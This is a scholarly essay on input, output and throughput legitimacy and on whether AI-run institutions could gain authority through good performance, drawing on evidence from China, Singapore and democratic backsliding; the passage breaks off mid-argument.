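# Input and Output Legitimacy, and Authority Earned by AI Performance

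## What legitimacy is and where it comes from

Political legitimacy is an institution's right to rule or, as most social scientists use the term, the belief among the people it governs that it has that right. A government can base its claim to legitimacy on people's participation in choosing it and its policies, which political scientists call input legitimacy. It can also base the claim on its success in solving problems and serving the common interest, which they call output legitimacy. The two terms date from 1970 and became standard in arguments about the European Union. They are now also useful for discussing AI, because the usual reason for letting an AI system make a decision is that it makes the decision better.

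Suppose a town council closes a shopping street to cars. One shopkeeper opposed the closure, challenged it in court and lost, and she still thinks it is a mistake that will drive away customers. Her supplier's driver could use the street at six in the morning with almost no risk of a fine. Why should she tell him to take another route, and if she does, what motivates her?

What she ought to do depends on the council's normative legitimacy, its actual moral right to rule, whatever anyone believes about it. Her behavior depends at least partly on perceived legitimacy, the belief of the governed that the council has that right. Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive sense of the word to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief,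 and that the belief makes order more stable than self-interest or habit does.

People's beliefs about whether an authority has the right to rule can be wrong. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, say that legitimacy in their sense implies only that the population acquiesces, and that governments have often drawn on it to win support for morally dubious laws. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between defining legitimacy as a right and defining it as a belief. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs, which takes more than their believing it is legitimate. A shopkeeper who trusts the council only because it hid a rigged contract from her would be mistaken by her own standards.

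Neither usage requires the decision to be good. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, since legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. So the shopkeeper may be right about the closure and still have a duty to respect it, because legitimacy can oblige people to obey decisions they disagree with.

### Obeying an institution and merely using it

Authority is the standing to issue decisions that others treat as binding. Power is broader and includes the ability of a man with a gun to make a van take another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the two by the reasons people have to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directive gives people a reason to act because of who issued it, regardless of its content. If a council closes a street to vans, a shopkeeper keeps her van out because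 the council decided so, and she would have the same reason if it had closed the next street instead. An institution can receive this deference without having a right to it, which philosophers call de facto authority.

The same entry separates practical authorities, which issue directives, from theoretical ones, whose judgement is a reason to believe something. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example of the theoretical kind. A patient who ignores it may be foolish but hasn't disobeyed anyone, whereas a driver who ignores a speed limit has disobeyed a practical authority.

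Most of the influence AI systems have over people today is closer to the doctor's. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, describe recommendation algorithms and customer-service chatbots as governing people only softly, because people can turn the guidance down. Reliance is using an institution because it is useful, with no view about its right to bind. Allegiance is a readiness to accept an institution's decisions as binding and to support it against rivals, even after an unwelcome decision. Someone who follows a navigation app every day relies on it, but such heavy use is poor evidence of allegiance. She would show allegiance only if she took a slower route because the app had assigned it to her, and stayed with the app when a competitor offered a faster one.

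### By the people and for the people

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he holds that any argument about legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collectively binding decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's formula of government "of the people, by the people, for the people".

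Government *by* the people means that binding decisions come from the citizens' authentic preferences. The shopkeeper should obey because the rule is in some sense her own, not imposed by an outsider. Government *for* the people means that decisions serve the common interest. She should obey because a body with the power to bind everyone can deal with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. For example, one driver cannot make the street quiet by leaving the car at home.

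Both arguments treat "the people" as if they were one person, but Scharpf spends much of his effort on what happens when people disagree. One option is for a government to act only by consensus. Anyone who has agreed to a decision has no grounds for complaint, but a few holdouts can block any solution. Another option is to let the majority decide, but then someone has to explain why the outvoted are obliged to accept the decision. Scharpf doesn't think it is enough that everyone had an equal vote. He compares this argument to the logic of a duel, where the loser of a fair fight may not complain, and he doubts that ordinary citizens should find it persuasive.

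His own answer is that majority rule binds the minority only if the majority counts the minority's welfare among its own aims. People can expect that of each other where they share a "we identity", a sense of belonging together and facing a common fate. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Denmark is merged into Germany and the Danes get full representation in the German parliament. They would still not accept that its majority was entitled to rule them. The output argument also needs a shared identity, since somebody has to settle whose common interest counts, but the input argument depends on it more.

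Scharpf's output legitimacy requires both effective solutions and limits on what a government may do with its power, though later writers often reduce it to efficiency. The limits come from constitutional rights, independent courts, checks and balances, open public debate, and elections that make office-holders answer for their conduct. They are meant to stop a majority from abusing minorities and officials from serving themselves and their clients. Elections therefore belong to both input and output legitimacy, because they express what people want and also guard against abuse by rulers. A traffic authority that halved accidents, but that nobody could stop from fining its critics, would fall short on output as well as on input. Anyone who argues that AI should govern because it would perform better has so far addressed about half of what Scharpf included in output legitimacy.

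The two halves can also conflict. Every court or second chamber that can veto a measure protects somebody but also slows the government down, and countries balance these effects very differently. Scharpf contrasts Britain's concentrated powers with Germany's coalitions, opposition veto in the federal chamber and activist constitutional court.

Scholars have applied the distinction most extensively to the European Union. By the 1990s national governments had lost much of their control over capital, trade and taxable income, and they hoped to regain some of it by acting together. But Scharpf thought Europeans lacked enough common identity for a majority to impose serious sacrifices on a minority. The Union therefore relied on means other than majority rule. Its central bank was even more independent of political control than the German central bank its designers drew on, its court extended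 market rules through interpretation, and most of its legislation passed by broad consensus among governments.

He was uncomfortable with the result. When governments rely on output arguments alone, he warned, they start to sound paternalistic, insisting that they are doing their best in dangerous circumstances and that demands for more control only make the job harder. Elections come to focus on personalities and scandals, or on the stock market and the unemployment rate, whether or not the government affected either.

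Some regimes are seen as legitimate mainly because of results such as growth, order and services. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy, and the best-known examples are one-party states.

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment he ran with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale on whether people want a say for its own sake or for what it gets them. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. The recipient was picked at random by default, but participants could give up some income to have a vote instead, under one of three rules: the winner took everything, the three most popular organisations shared the money, or each organisation received a share in proportion to its votes. Participants paid more for a vote, and paid the tax more honestly,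 when their vote carried more influence.

Engel concludes that, despite their apparent taste for participation, participants sought input legitimacy as a means to output legitimacy, since most of them believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel's explanation seems plausible for students choosing among causes they mostly found agreeable, but none of them, unlike the shopkeeper, was outvoted on something that hurt them.

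### What happens in between

The words "input" and "output" come from David Easton, an American political scientist who in 1965 described politics as a system. Citizens feed in demands and support, and decisions and actions come out. Easton said little about what happens in between. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses the term "throughput legitimacy" for legitimacy that comes from the quality of that process. It depends on whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get the information, whether organised groups have access to the people drafting the rules, and whether the process works efficiently. Schmidt adds government *with* the people to Lincoln's "government of the people, by the people, for the people".

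Research on procedural justice adds fair treatment to this list. Levi and colleagues describe it as neutral, transparent, rule-based procedure that respects people and their rights. For the shopkeeper, the relevant facts would be whether the council published its traffic counts, heard the traders before it voted, gave reasons and allowed an appeal.

The categories overlap. Schmidt concedes that a lobbying group's work might count as throughput, input or, if its recommendations become policy, even output. Scharpf places accountability under output, while she places it under throughput. Still, the throughput category is useful for describing the European Union. In her account, effective policy and consultation with interest groups happen mostly at the European level while the voting that matters happens mostly at the national level, so citizens elect national politicians who are left with less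 to decide.

Easton also distinguished specific support, which depends on a system's current results, from diffuse support, which attaches to the institution itself and survives bad results. *Political Support*, a set of lecture slides on Easton's model, describes diffuse support as a durable reservoir made up of trust and a sense that the system fits one's own values. Easton also classified support by whether its object is the people in office, the regime that gives them their powers, or the political community. Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, points out that this allows a government facing someone who rejects a policy to appeal to support at a higher level. The shopkeeper may despise the councillors and plan to vote them out, but still keep the van off the street because she accepts that town councils decide such things.

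Good performance produces specific support more or less by definition. Whether years of good performance build diffuse support is an empirical question, and much of the speculation about AI and allegiance depends on the answer.

### What a ruler gains from it

A government can obtain compliance through threats, through rewards, or because people believe they ought to comply. Scharpf acknowledges that every state uses threats and rewards, and that most obedience is habit. Belief becomes important when a rule requires a sacrifice and people could evade it at little risk. He adds that the need for legitimacy rises with the sacrifice. Conscription, for example, needs far more legitimacy than a parking rule does.

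Researchers have studied the link between legitimacy and compliance most in the case of taxes. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, uses the term quasi-voluntary compliance for paying taxes that the law requires, but out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. In her account, a citizen who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate pays only under coercion. A citizen who thinks it trustworthy but not legitimate, meaning that it keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers services, pays as long as she believes it will make free-riders pay too. A citizen who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate pays without coercion or that assurance.

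That middle case is the relevant one for AI. Levi writes that legitimacy resting only on the provision of goods and services is arguably not legitimacy at all. It is closer to a trade, which people stop honouring when they suspect that others are cheating. If she is right, an institution with nothing to offer except good results would keep the shopkeeper's cooperation only as long as it kept delivering them and policing everyone else.

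Levi admits that nobody has managed to vary the three conditions and see what citizens do, so the evidence for her scheme is indirect.

Some of that support is historical. Levi and colleagues write that Britain got its first income tax only once citizens believed that the money would reach the public treasury and not private pockets. The same paper draws on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and finds considerable evidence that those who saw their government as trustworthy and procedurally fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey recorded only stated willingness and did not measure whether anyone paid. *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, a review chapter, reports that across the research, people who trust their government more are generally more willing to pay.

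Compliance is an imperfect sign of belief in legitimacy. Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, finds that people were more likely to comply voluntarily with COVID rules when they thought the government and its agencies were trustworthy, but also cites British evidence that people who could least afford to comply were less likely to do so. Those people may still have accepted the government's authority.

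The most telling case here is trade unions, which Levi studied with John Ahlquist in the United States and Australia. No union leadership kept its legitimacy without delivering wages, benefits and job security, and delivering these was enough for ordinary compliance. Some dockworkers' unions also asked members to risk their pay, their jobs and even jail by refusing cargo in protest at Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the 1930s or South African apartheid in the 1980s. Members were more likely to agree where leaders were accountable, members voted on officers and contracts, and anyone could speak up. After debating the matter, nearly all of them went along, including those who had disagreed. These unions were voluntary bodies with their own traditions, so one should be careful about applying the finding to states.

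### The same closure from three different bodies

Suppose the order to close the street could come from the elected council, an expert transport agency, or an AI-run institution. An AI-run institution is a body in which AI systems make the binding decisions, whether or not a human signs them. If a clerk signs every order and never departs from the system's recommendation, the system is still making the decisions.

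| Source of legitimacy | Elected council | Expert agency | AI-run body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The shopkeeper could vote, and can help to vote the councillors out | Indirect: elected politicians created the agency and set its task | Indirect at best, and only if elected politicians gave it the task |
| Output | Safer streets if the plan works; rights, courts and the next election guard against abuse | Expertise is its main claim; statute and courts set the limits | Possibly the best plan of the three; protection against abuse has to come from other institutions |
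| Throughput | Open meeting, recorded vote, named people to blame | Consultation, published reasons, appeal | Could hear and answer every resident; hard to establish why it decided as it did |

The agency's column shows that democracies already live with binding decisions by people nobody elected. An AI-run body could in principle copy this arrangement, and it might do better on throughput, since it need not tire of answering objections. But its opacity would be a problem there, because, as Engel notes, about the only way to learn how today's leading models reach a decision is to run experiments on them. He grants that the human brain is no more transparent, but people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with human decision-makers.

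Output legitimacy also poses a difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Engel and colleagues gave four language models dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to redirect a runaway trolley. When the choice was to push someone off a bridge or give up one patient for five others, only Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant. The researchers then instructed the models to reason by a particular moral theory. Google's Gemini largely followed the instruction, Mistral's model did so to a degree, Meta's Llama hardly changed, and Claude resisted the instruction to weigh only the numbers. A town that let one of these systems decide on the closure would be adopting someone else's view of the common interest, and might not be able to replace it with its own.

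### Who may regulate AI, and whether AI may rule

Much writing about "AI governance" concerns which humans have the right to make rules for AI, a different subject from this report's. Erman and Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, call that subject governance *of* AI and distinguish it from governance *by* AI, in which institutions use AI systems to govern people.

They compare the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, with Microsoft's internal principles for responsible AI. The stated values are hard to tell apart, and Microsoft's rules might well have the larger effect. But a chain of authorisation and delegation connects EU citizens only to the EU's rules, not to Microsoft's. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) extend the inquiry to what such governance may control, who should have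 a say in it and how it should come about.

Settling all of this would still leave open whether an AI system may rule. A perfectly democratic parliament could regulate AI companies strictly and then either hand the town's streets to an AI-run body or refuse to. Erman and Furendal distinguish bodies that citizens authorise directly, such as a parliament, from bodies to which an authorised body delegates limited tasks, such as a benefits office. They see no reason in principle why AI could not fill a delegated role. But they rule out an AI system as the ultimate source of legitimacy, setting the aims of the political community itself, even if it decided better than people do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they likewise conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would damage political legitimacy.

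They consider the obvious objection that voters could authorise an AI system to decide for them, just as they authorise members of parliament. They reply that this treats the agenda as already set, when the people bound by the rules ought to deliberate on it and decide it together. This reply works for someone who already accepts, as both authors do, that legitimacy requires a democratic minimum. Someone who thinks that sufficiently good results can justify rule will not accept that premise, and would need a separate argument. The reply is also not a prediction of what the shopkeeper would come to believe after ten years of well-run streets.

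## Performance legitimacy in one-party states

One-party states offer the closest available evidence on what people come to believe after years of good results from rulers they cannot vote out. The main case is China, where the Communist Party has governed since 1949 without a competitive national election and has overseen four decades of fast growth. Singapore is harder to classify because it holds elections that the same party has always won.

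### Results as proof and results as payment

Max Weber sorted legitimate authority into three types. People obey legal authority because they accept the rules behind it, traditional authority because they hold old customs sacred, and charismatic authority because they believe that a particular leader has exceptional gifts. Weber (1922) wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that charismatic authority is likely to disappear if the leader fails for long, above all if his followers get no benefit from him. One of his examples was the emperor of China, who inherited his charisma but could still lose it. After a defeat, a drought, a flood or a bad omen in the sky, he had to do public penance and might even have to abdicate, because the event showed that he was not a legitimate Son of Heaven.

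The doctrine behind this, the Mandate of Heaven, is about three thousand years old. The Zhou kings used it to justify overthrowing the Shang dynasty. It holds that Heaven gives the right to rule to a virtuous house and takes it away from one that governs badly. The doctrine supported the current ruler and, after the fact, any rebel who replaced him. In *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), the sociologist Dingxin Zhao treats it as part of a long Chinese tradition of justifying power by performance. He distinguishes performance legitimacy from ideological legitimacy, which comes from the values a state upholds, and procedural legitimacy, which comes from accepted processes such as regular competitive elections.

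In Weber's account, subjects already owed obedience to the rightful emperor, and a good harvest was evidence that their ruler was that man. One flood was only weak evidence against him, and penance might be enough to answer it. By contrast, a modern government that offers prosperity in return for acquiescence has made something closer to the exchange that Levi described, and a missed target breaks it. The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy* quotes Zhao, who calls this kind of legitimacy "intrinsically unstable" because it carries concrete promises. People could regard an AI-run institution's record as proof that it is fit to decide, or as what they get in return for putting up with it. I expect the second attitude to make the public more fickle.

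Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, objects to calling any of this legitimacy. She points out that Weber wanted to know why people keep accepting some regimes even when they perform badly, and that approval based only on good outcomes cannot explain this. She also notes that Chinese leaders tend to make a different claim. In 2015 Wang Qishan, who then ran the Party's anti-corruption campaign, told foreign visitors that the Party's legitimacy came from history and rested on the will and choice of the people. He didn't mention growth. This is a kind of input argument, in which the people chose the Party once, through a revolution, and do not need to choose again.

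### Huntington's dilemma

In *The Third Wave* (1991), a book about the countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington explained why a claim to rule based on results is hard to sustain. He argued that when a democratic government fails, voters remove it and the system survives. Authoritarian regimes have no such procedure, so citizens who think their rulers have failed cannot remove them without removing the regime. The regime therefore loses its claim to rule when its leaders lose their reputation.

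Success also creates problems for these regimes. People get used to what they have, so a new road earns the government less credit ten years later, when it has potholes. A regime that took power to solve a particular problem, such as a guerrilla war, looks unnecessary once it has done so. Growth also tends to create an educated urban middle class that wants a say in politics. South Korea and Taiwan grew very fast under authoritarian rule, and both moved to democracy from the late 1980s.

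This prediction is suspiciously hard to refute, since good and bad results both lead to the same outcome. But its parts can be tested separately. Bad results should damage support for the regime, not only for particular officials. People who have gained should become harder to please, and those who have gained most should start to think they could manage without the Party.

### Thirteen years of satisfaction surveys

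The longest independent record of Chinese opinion about government comes from Harvard's Ash Center. A Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 urban and rural residents face to face, in eight waves between 2003 and 2016. Respondents rated each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports that the share satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1% to 93.1%. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 43.6% to 70.2%.

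Better services seem to explain much of the change. In 2003 a new leadership under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao began to build a basic safety net for people the boom had left behind. Between 2005 and 2011 the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32% to 82.8%. Satisfaction then rose most among the people these programmes were meant to help. The average rating of township government rose by 0.78 points in the rural interior, against 0.19 in rural areas near the coast. When Cunningham and his co-authors controlled for local spending on health, education and welfare, for roads, and for the gap between urban and rural incomes, most of the regional difference disappeared. The evidence is correlational, but propaganda alone would be unlikely to produce a pattern that follows local budgets so closely.

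Performance explains the level of support much less well. In 2003, 86% of respondents already approved of the central government, and two years later 58% of villagers still had none of the six kinds of insurance and welfare listed in the survey. Township and county governments, which provided most basic services, got the lowest ratings in every wave. In the United States, local politicians are usually more popular than federal ones. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, attributes the Chinese pattern to the central government's strategy of presenting itself as virtuous and letting local officials take the blame for distorting its policies.

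This gives the Party a partial answer to Huntington. Citizens who can't vote out a bad official can still see Beijing remove one. After Xi Jinping came to power, an anti-corruption campaign led to the arrest of more than 100,000 officials. The share of respondents who thought local officials were generally clean had fallen to 35.4% in 2011 but rose to 65.3% by 2016. However, Truex cites work by Wang and Dickson which found that investigations signal a commitment to clean government but also reveal how much corruption there was.

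### How much of the support is fear?

Chinese survey respondents have good reasons to be careful, because they don't know who is really asking or who will see their answers. Truex adds that some people treat a survey like a school exam with a correct answer. He and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Others may answer but exaggerate their support.

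A list experiment tries to get round this by hiding each person's answer. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in the spring of 2018. They showed one randomly chosen group a list consisting of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police, and asked how many of these they trusted, but not which ones. A second group saw the same list with the central government added. Someone in this group who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they trust the government. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference between their average answers gives the share who trust the central government. For example, if the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.7, that share would be about 70%.

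When asked directly, 90.4% of Nicholson and Huang's respondents said they trusted the central government, but the estimate from the list experiment was 76.7%. The gap was much smaller for local government, with 72.3% expressing trust when asked directly and an estimate of 67% from the list experiment.

Tang; Li and colleagues; Robinson and Tannenberg; and Carter, Carter and Schick have run similar experiments. Hickel's *Support for government in China* sets their estimates side by side. Truex, as well as Nicholson and Huang, reports how far these estimates fall below the answers to direct questions.

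| Study | Sample | Estimate from the list | Gap from direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2016) | Face to face, national | 88% trust the central government | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Online | 62% trust national leaders | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Online | 66% have confidence in the national government | About 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online | 76.7% trust the central government | 13.7 points |
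| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Online | 65–70% support Xi Jinping | 25–30 points |

The gap seems to reflect politeness, or deference to a social norm, as well as fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour more to make a good impression also exaggerated their trust in the central government more. As the researchers had expected, people with high incomes, who have more to lose, exaggerated too, while people with low incomes did not. Even the lower figures may be too high, because a respondent who thinks the authorities can read everything on her phone may not trust the list either.

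Online panels also overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs. Tang's small gap comes from the only nationally representative sample in the table, but that survey was done in 2012–13, before much of the tightening under Xi. Truex concludes that the Party probably has broad support, though not the near-unanimous support it often claims. Support of between three fifths and three quarters seems a reasonable reading of the online studies.

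Nicholson and Huang also asked about a specific decision, China's removal of the limit on presidential terms in March 2018. Among those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the change, but the list estimate was 22.6 points lower, at about 37%. The sample was too small to rule out a narrow majority in favor. Still, many people apparently trusted the central government while disliking one of its most important decisions, which could reflect either allegiance or resignation.

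### What slower growth has done

China's official growth rate fell from about 14% in 2007 to under 7% in 2016, and even if officials inflated the figures, growth did slow. Satisfaction with the central government was 92.3% in 2007 and 93.1% in 2016. Support therefore did not simply follow growth, perhaps because the Party had changed what it offered. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes much of the country's success to the state's capacity to change course when earlier policies have bad side effects. The shift from pursuing growth above all else to providing rural health insurance fits that description.

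Satisfaction did weaken on some measures. The share of people *very* satisfied with the central government fell from 45% in 2009 to 31.6% in 2016, although most of the decline seems to come from people shifting to "fairly satisfied". Satisfaction with township governments dropped by nine points between 2011 and 2015 but recovered in 2016.

The Ash Center series ends in 2016, before the property slump and the pandemic. For the years since, the best evidence comes from surveys about how people explain wealth and poverty. The sociologist Martin Whyte and his colleagues interviewed 2,500 to 3,300 people in person in each of 2004, 2009 and 2014. Whyte found that most people thought the poor lacked ability, effort or education, and expected their own lives to improve, even though inequality had grown enormously and many observers expected a "social volcano" to erupt. In 2023 Whyte, Scott Rozelle,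 Michael Alisky and others repeated the questions in three online surveys with about 33,000 respondents in total.

Mazzocco and Kennedy report in *Is It Me or the Economic System?* that Chinese respondents' agreement with the statement "In our country, effort is always rewarded" fell from 62% in 2004 to 28% in 2023. Unequal opportunity rose from fifth to first among the explanations for poverty, and an unfair economic structure rose from ninth to third. The share who considered lack of effort an important cause of poverty fell from well over 60% in 2014 to 33% in 2023. Whyte told WAMC in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (2024) that 31.3% now disagreed that hard work is always rewarded, which leaves a large group in the middle.

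Part of the change may come from the switch from interviewers to an app, since people may be more willing to complain on a screen than to a stranger. But the South China Morning Post reported that the 2023 surveys ran through Alipay, a finance app that most users have linked to their real identity, which could equally have made respondents more guarded. A change of method also seems unlikely to explain why respondents ranked the causes of poverty so differently.

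None of these questions is about the Party. Someone can believe that connections matter more than effort and still think the government is the best hope of changing that. The team's article, *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, finds no imminent threat to political stability, though it predicts that leaders will meet more scepticism when they try to mobilise people. The researchers also found that people expected less income growth than before. This complicates Huntington's account, because expectations that rise with success can apparently fall again, which makes them easier to meet.

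*China from the Ground Up*, by Liu, Guang and colleagues, reports on University of California San Diego surveys that do include questions about the political system. The surveys covered about 1,000 city-dwellers online in each of 16 waves from 2019 to January 2024. In September 2022, during the harshest phase of the "zero-COVID" lockdowns, the share of respondents with a job dropped sharply and trust in the central government fell to its lowest recorded level. Protests broke out in several cities that November, and the government abandoned the policy within weeks. Yet pride in the political system stayed at around four on a five-point scale, only about 0.2 points below its peak. The questions were direct, so the level is probably inflated, but the dip is harder to dismiss.

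Recent surveys provide limited evidence about public views of the regime. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found broad confidence in the economy between April and June 2025, despite the property slump and weak consumer spending. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality* describes growing anger about privilege in the same year, with youth unemployment near 20%. Confidence in the national economy and anger about who benefits from it can coexist. Political sensitivity helps explain why the recent data are thin. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* reports that its survey kept to foreign policy to avoid the sensitivities of domestic politics.

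### Other reasons to support the Party

If support has held up better than the economy, something besides results must be helping to sustain it. Propaganda may be part of the explanation, but it has limits. In June 2016 Cunningham and his co-authors matched people's ratings of their local air with pollution readings from the same place and day. The two were correlated, and people who rated the air worse also gave local government lower marks for its environmental work. Censorship had not stopped them from noticing the smog. It may be more effective at shaping whom they blame for it, which would fit the gap between ratings of the central and local governments.

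The same data contain a small piece of evidence for Huntington's point about expectations. People's life satisfaction depended less on how dirty the air was than on whether it was dirtier than usual for their city. They had got used to the normal level. If people adapt to clean air in the same way, a government that cleans the air gets credit at first but then has to improve something else.

Responsiveness to complaints is a better explanation, at least for local government. In each wave, about 15% of the Ash Center's respondents had dealt with local officials in the past year. The share of this group who said their problem had been completely resolved rose from 19.3% in 2004 to 55.9% in 2016. Legitimacy gained this way is partly throughput legitimacy. Input matters too. Truex cites a study by Melanie Manion, which found that elections for village leaders raised trust in the lowest level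 of government, but mainly where voters had a meaningful choice.

Nationalism could sustain support even when incomes fall. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that, in a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, respondents said they were willing to accept economic losses rather than give in to the United States in a new trade war. But this is the patriotic answer, and respondents gave up nothing by saying so. Scholars also disagree about how strong popular nationalism is. Zhao describes mass-based nationalism in China as weakly developed since Mao. According to Truex's summary, Pan and Xu analysed more than 460,000 online questionnaires and found that nationalism and a preference for authoritarian rule were correlated but distinct. Older people were less liberal than the young and also less nationalistic.

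Perry accepts repression as part of the explanation, but not all of it. List experiments can estimate how much fear distorts what people say. But the Party has not allowed any opposition politicians, so the experiments can't show what people would think if they had heard such politicians argue for thirty years.

### Singapore, where the winners hold elections

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959, winning every general election. Opposition parties compete, and voters cast secret ballots that officials count honestly. But the PAP also makes the election rules, which keep campaigns very short and place many seats in group constituencies, where a whole slate of candidates wins or loses together. Party leaders have also sued opponents for defamation. The party asks for votes largely on its record of public housing, clean administration and rising incomes.

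Zhao's categories of performance and procedural legitimacy are easy to distinguish in theory, but a Singaporean who votes for the PAP because the trains run well gives the party both. To separate them, we would need to know whether she would accept PAP rule without a vote, or accept an opposition government that ran the trains badly, and neither situation has occurred.

Elections have nevertheless changed how the party deals with failure. In 2011 its share of the vote fell to about 60%, its lowest since independence, amid anger about housing costs, immigration and ministers' very high pay. The government cut the pay, built more flats and slowed the intake of foreign workers. The party won about 70% in 2015, a few months after the death of its founding leader Lee Kuan Yew, then 61% in 2020 and 66% in 2025. Voters could punish poor results without threatening the state, and the rulers learned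 about the discontent while they could still respond. China's government has to get the same information from complaints, surveys and protests. But Singapore has never tested the most important part of Huntington's case for elections, that the system survives when its rulers lose.

### How long support outlasts bad results

Mazzocco and Kennedy expect disappointed Chinese citizens to withdraw rather than revolt, because open protest is so risky. Some already "lie down", or stop working hard, while others stay quiet or leave the country. In 2023 the United States stopped ten times as many Chinese migrants at its southern border as in the year before. Such withdrawal deprives a ruler of some of the willing cooperation that makes legitimacy valuable, even if the regime doesn't change.

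Those who have turned against the system do not agree on a replacement. Jee and Zhang, whose work Truex describes, interviewed 62 Chinese citizens and ran an online survey with a technique for sensitive questions. About 42% opposed the existing authoritarian system, and roughly half of these also rejected multi-party democracy. Those who rejected both tended to have high status that depended on the party-state, and worried about losing it under a different system. Huntington was right that success would produce prosperous critics, but many of those in China have a stake in the regime they criticise.

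China therefore offers some evidence that good results build a reserve of goodwill, which Easton called diffuse support. A decade of slowing growth and a disastrous year of lockdowns have reduced expressed support only slightly. However, China has not had a long depression since the reforms began, so nobody knows how large the reserve is, and Perry warns that even a large one will run out unless the regime keeps replenishing it. It is also hard to tell whether the Party's steady ratings reflect goodwill or the lack of an alternative, because no rival is allowed to offer to do better. Singapore may be a better guide for an institution that depends on its results and has to compete openly. The ruling party's vote share there has moved by about ten percentage points from one election to the next.

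## How far citizens of democracies trade procedure for results

Voters in most established democracies have changed their government many times, while Singapore's voters never have. In those democracies, researchers can therefore study whether bad results turn people against democracy itself or only against the party in power.

How willing citizens seem to trade procedure for results depends heavily on the survey question. People can be dissatisfied with the current government, with the way democracy works in their country, or with democracy as a form of government. A voter who dislikes the president may have no complaint about the constitution, and one who thinks lobbyists have captured parliament may want more democracy. Someone who would prefer military rule, however, rejects democracy itself. Across 24 countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2023, a median of 59% were dissatisfied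 with how their democracy was working, but a median of 77% thought representative democracy was a good way to govern.

These attitudes roughly follow Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support. Much of the argument about whether democracies must deliver results to survive comes from treating evidence about one attitude as evidence about another.

### Did democracies erode because they failed to deliver?

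Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and the press, usually by elected leaders. Well-known examples are Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Hungary after Viktor Orbán's victory in 2010. One popular explanation is that democracies stopped providing jobs, security and rising incomes, so disappointed citizens turned to politicians who promised results and cared little for the rules.

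Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, checked this explanation against twelve countries, including Brazil, Hungary, India, Poland, Turkey and the United States. They looked at the five years before the election that brought each backsliding leader to power. Inequality was falling in eight of the twelve countries and roughly stable in the others. Poverty was falling in nine. Growth was stable in most, and Bangladesh, India, the Philippines, Poland and Turkey were growing fast by regional and global standards. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn.

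Carothers and Hartnett also asked what voters thought they were choosing. Only three of the winners, Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Donald Trump in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, had campaigned on openly antidemocratic promises. Kais Saied, who later suspended Tunisia's democracy, was a constitutional lawyer who promised to give local government more power, and his opponent had ties to the old dictatorship. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that voters mostly wanted a change of government or a reformed democracy, and they blame the leaders who then dismantled democracy and the institutions that failed to stop them.

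Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni (2025), in *Delivering for Democracy*, objected to the choice of cases, because a study of backsliding has to include countries that did not backslide. Similarly, a doctor who found that most heart-attack patients did not smoke could not conclude that smoking is harmless without also knowing how many healthy people smoke.

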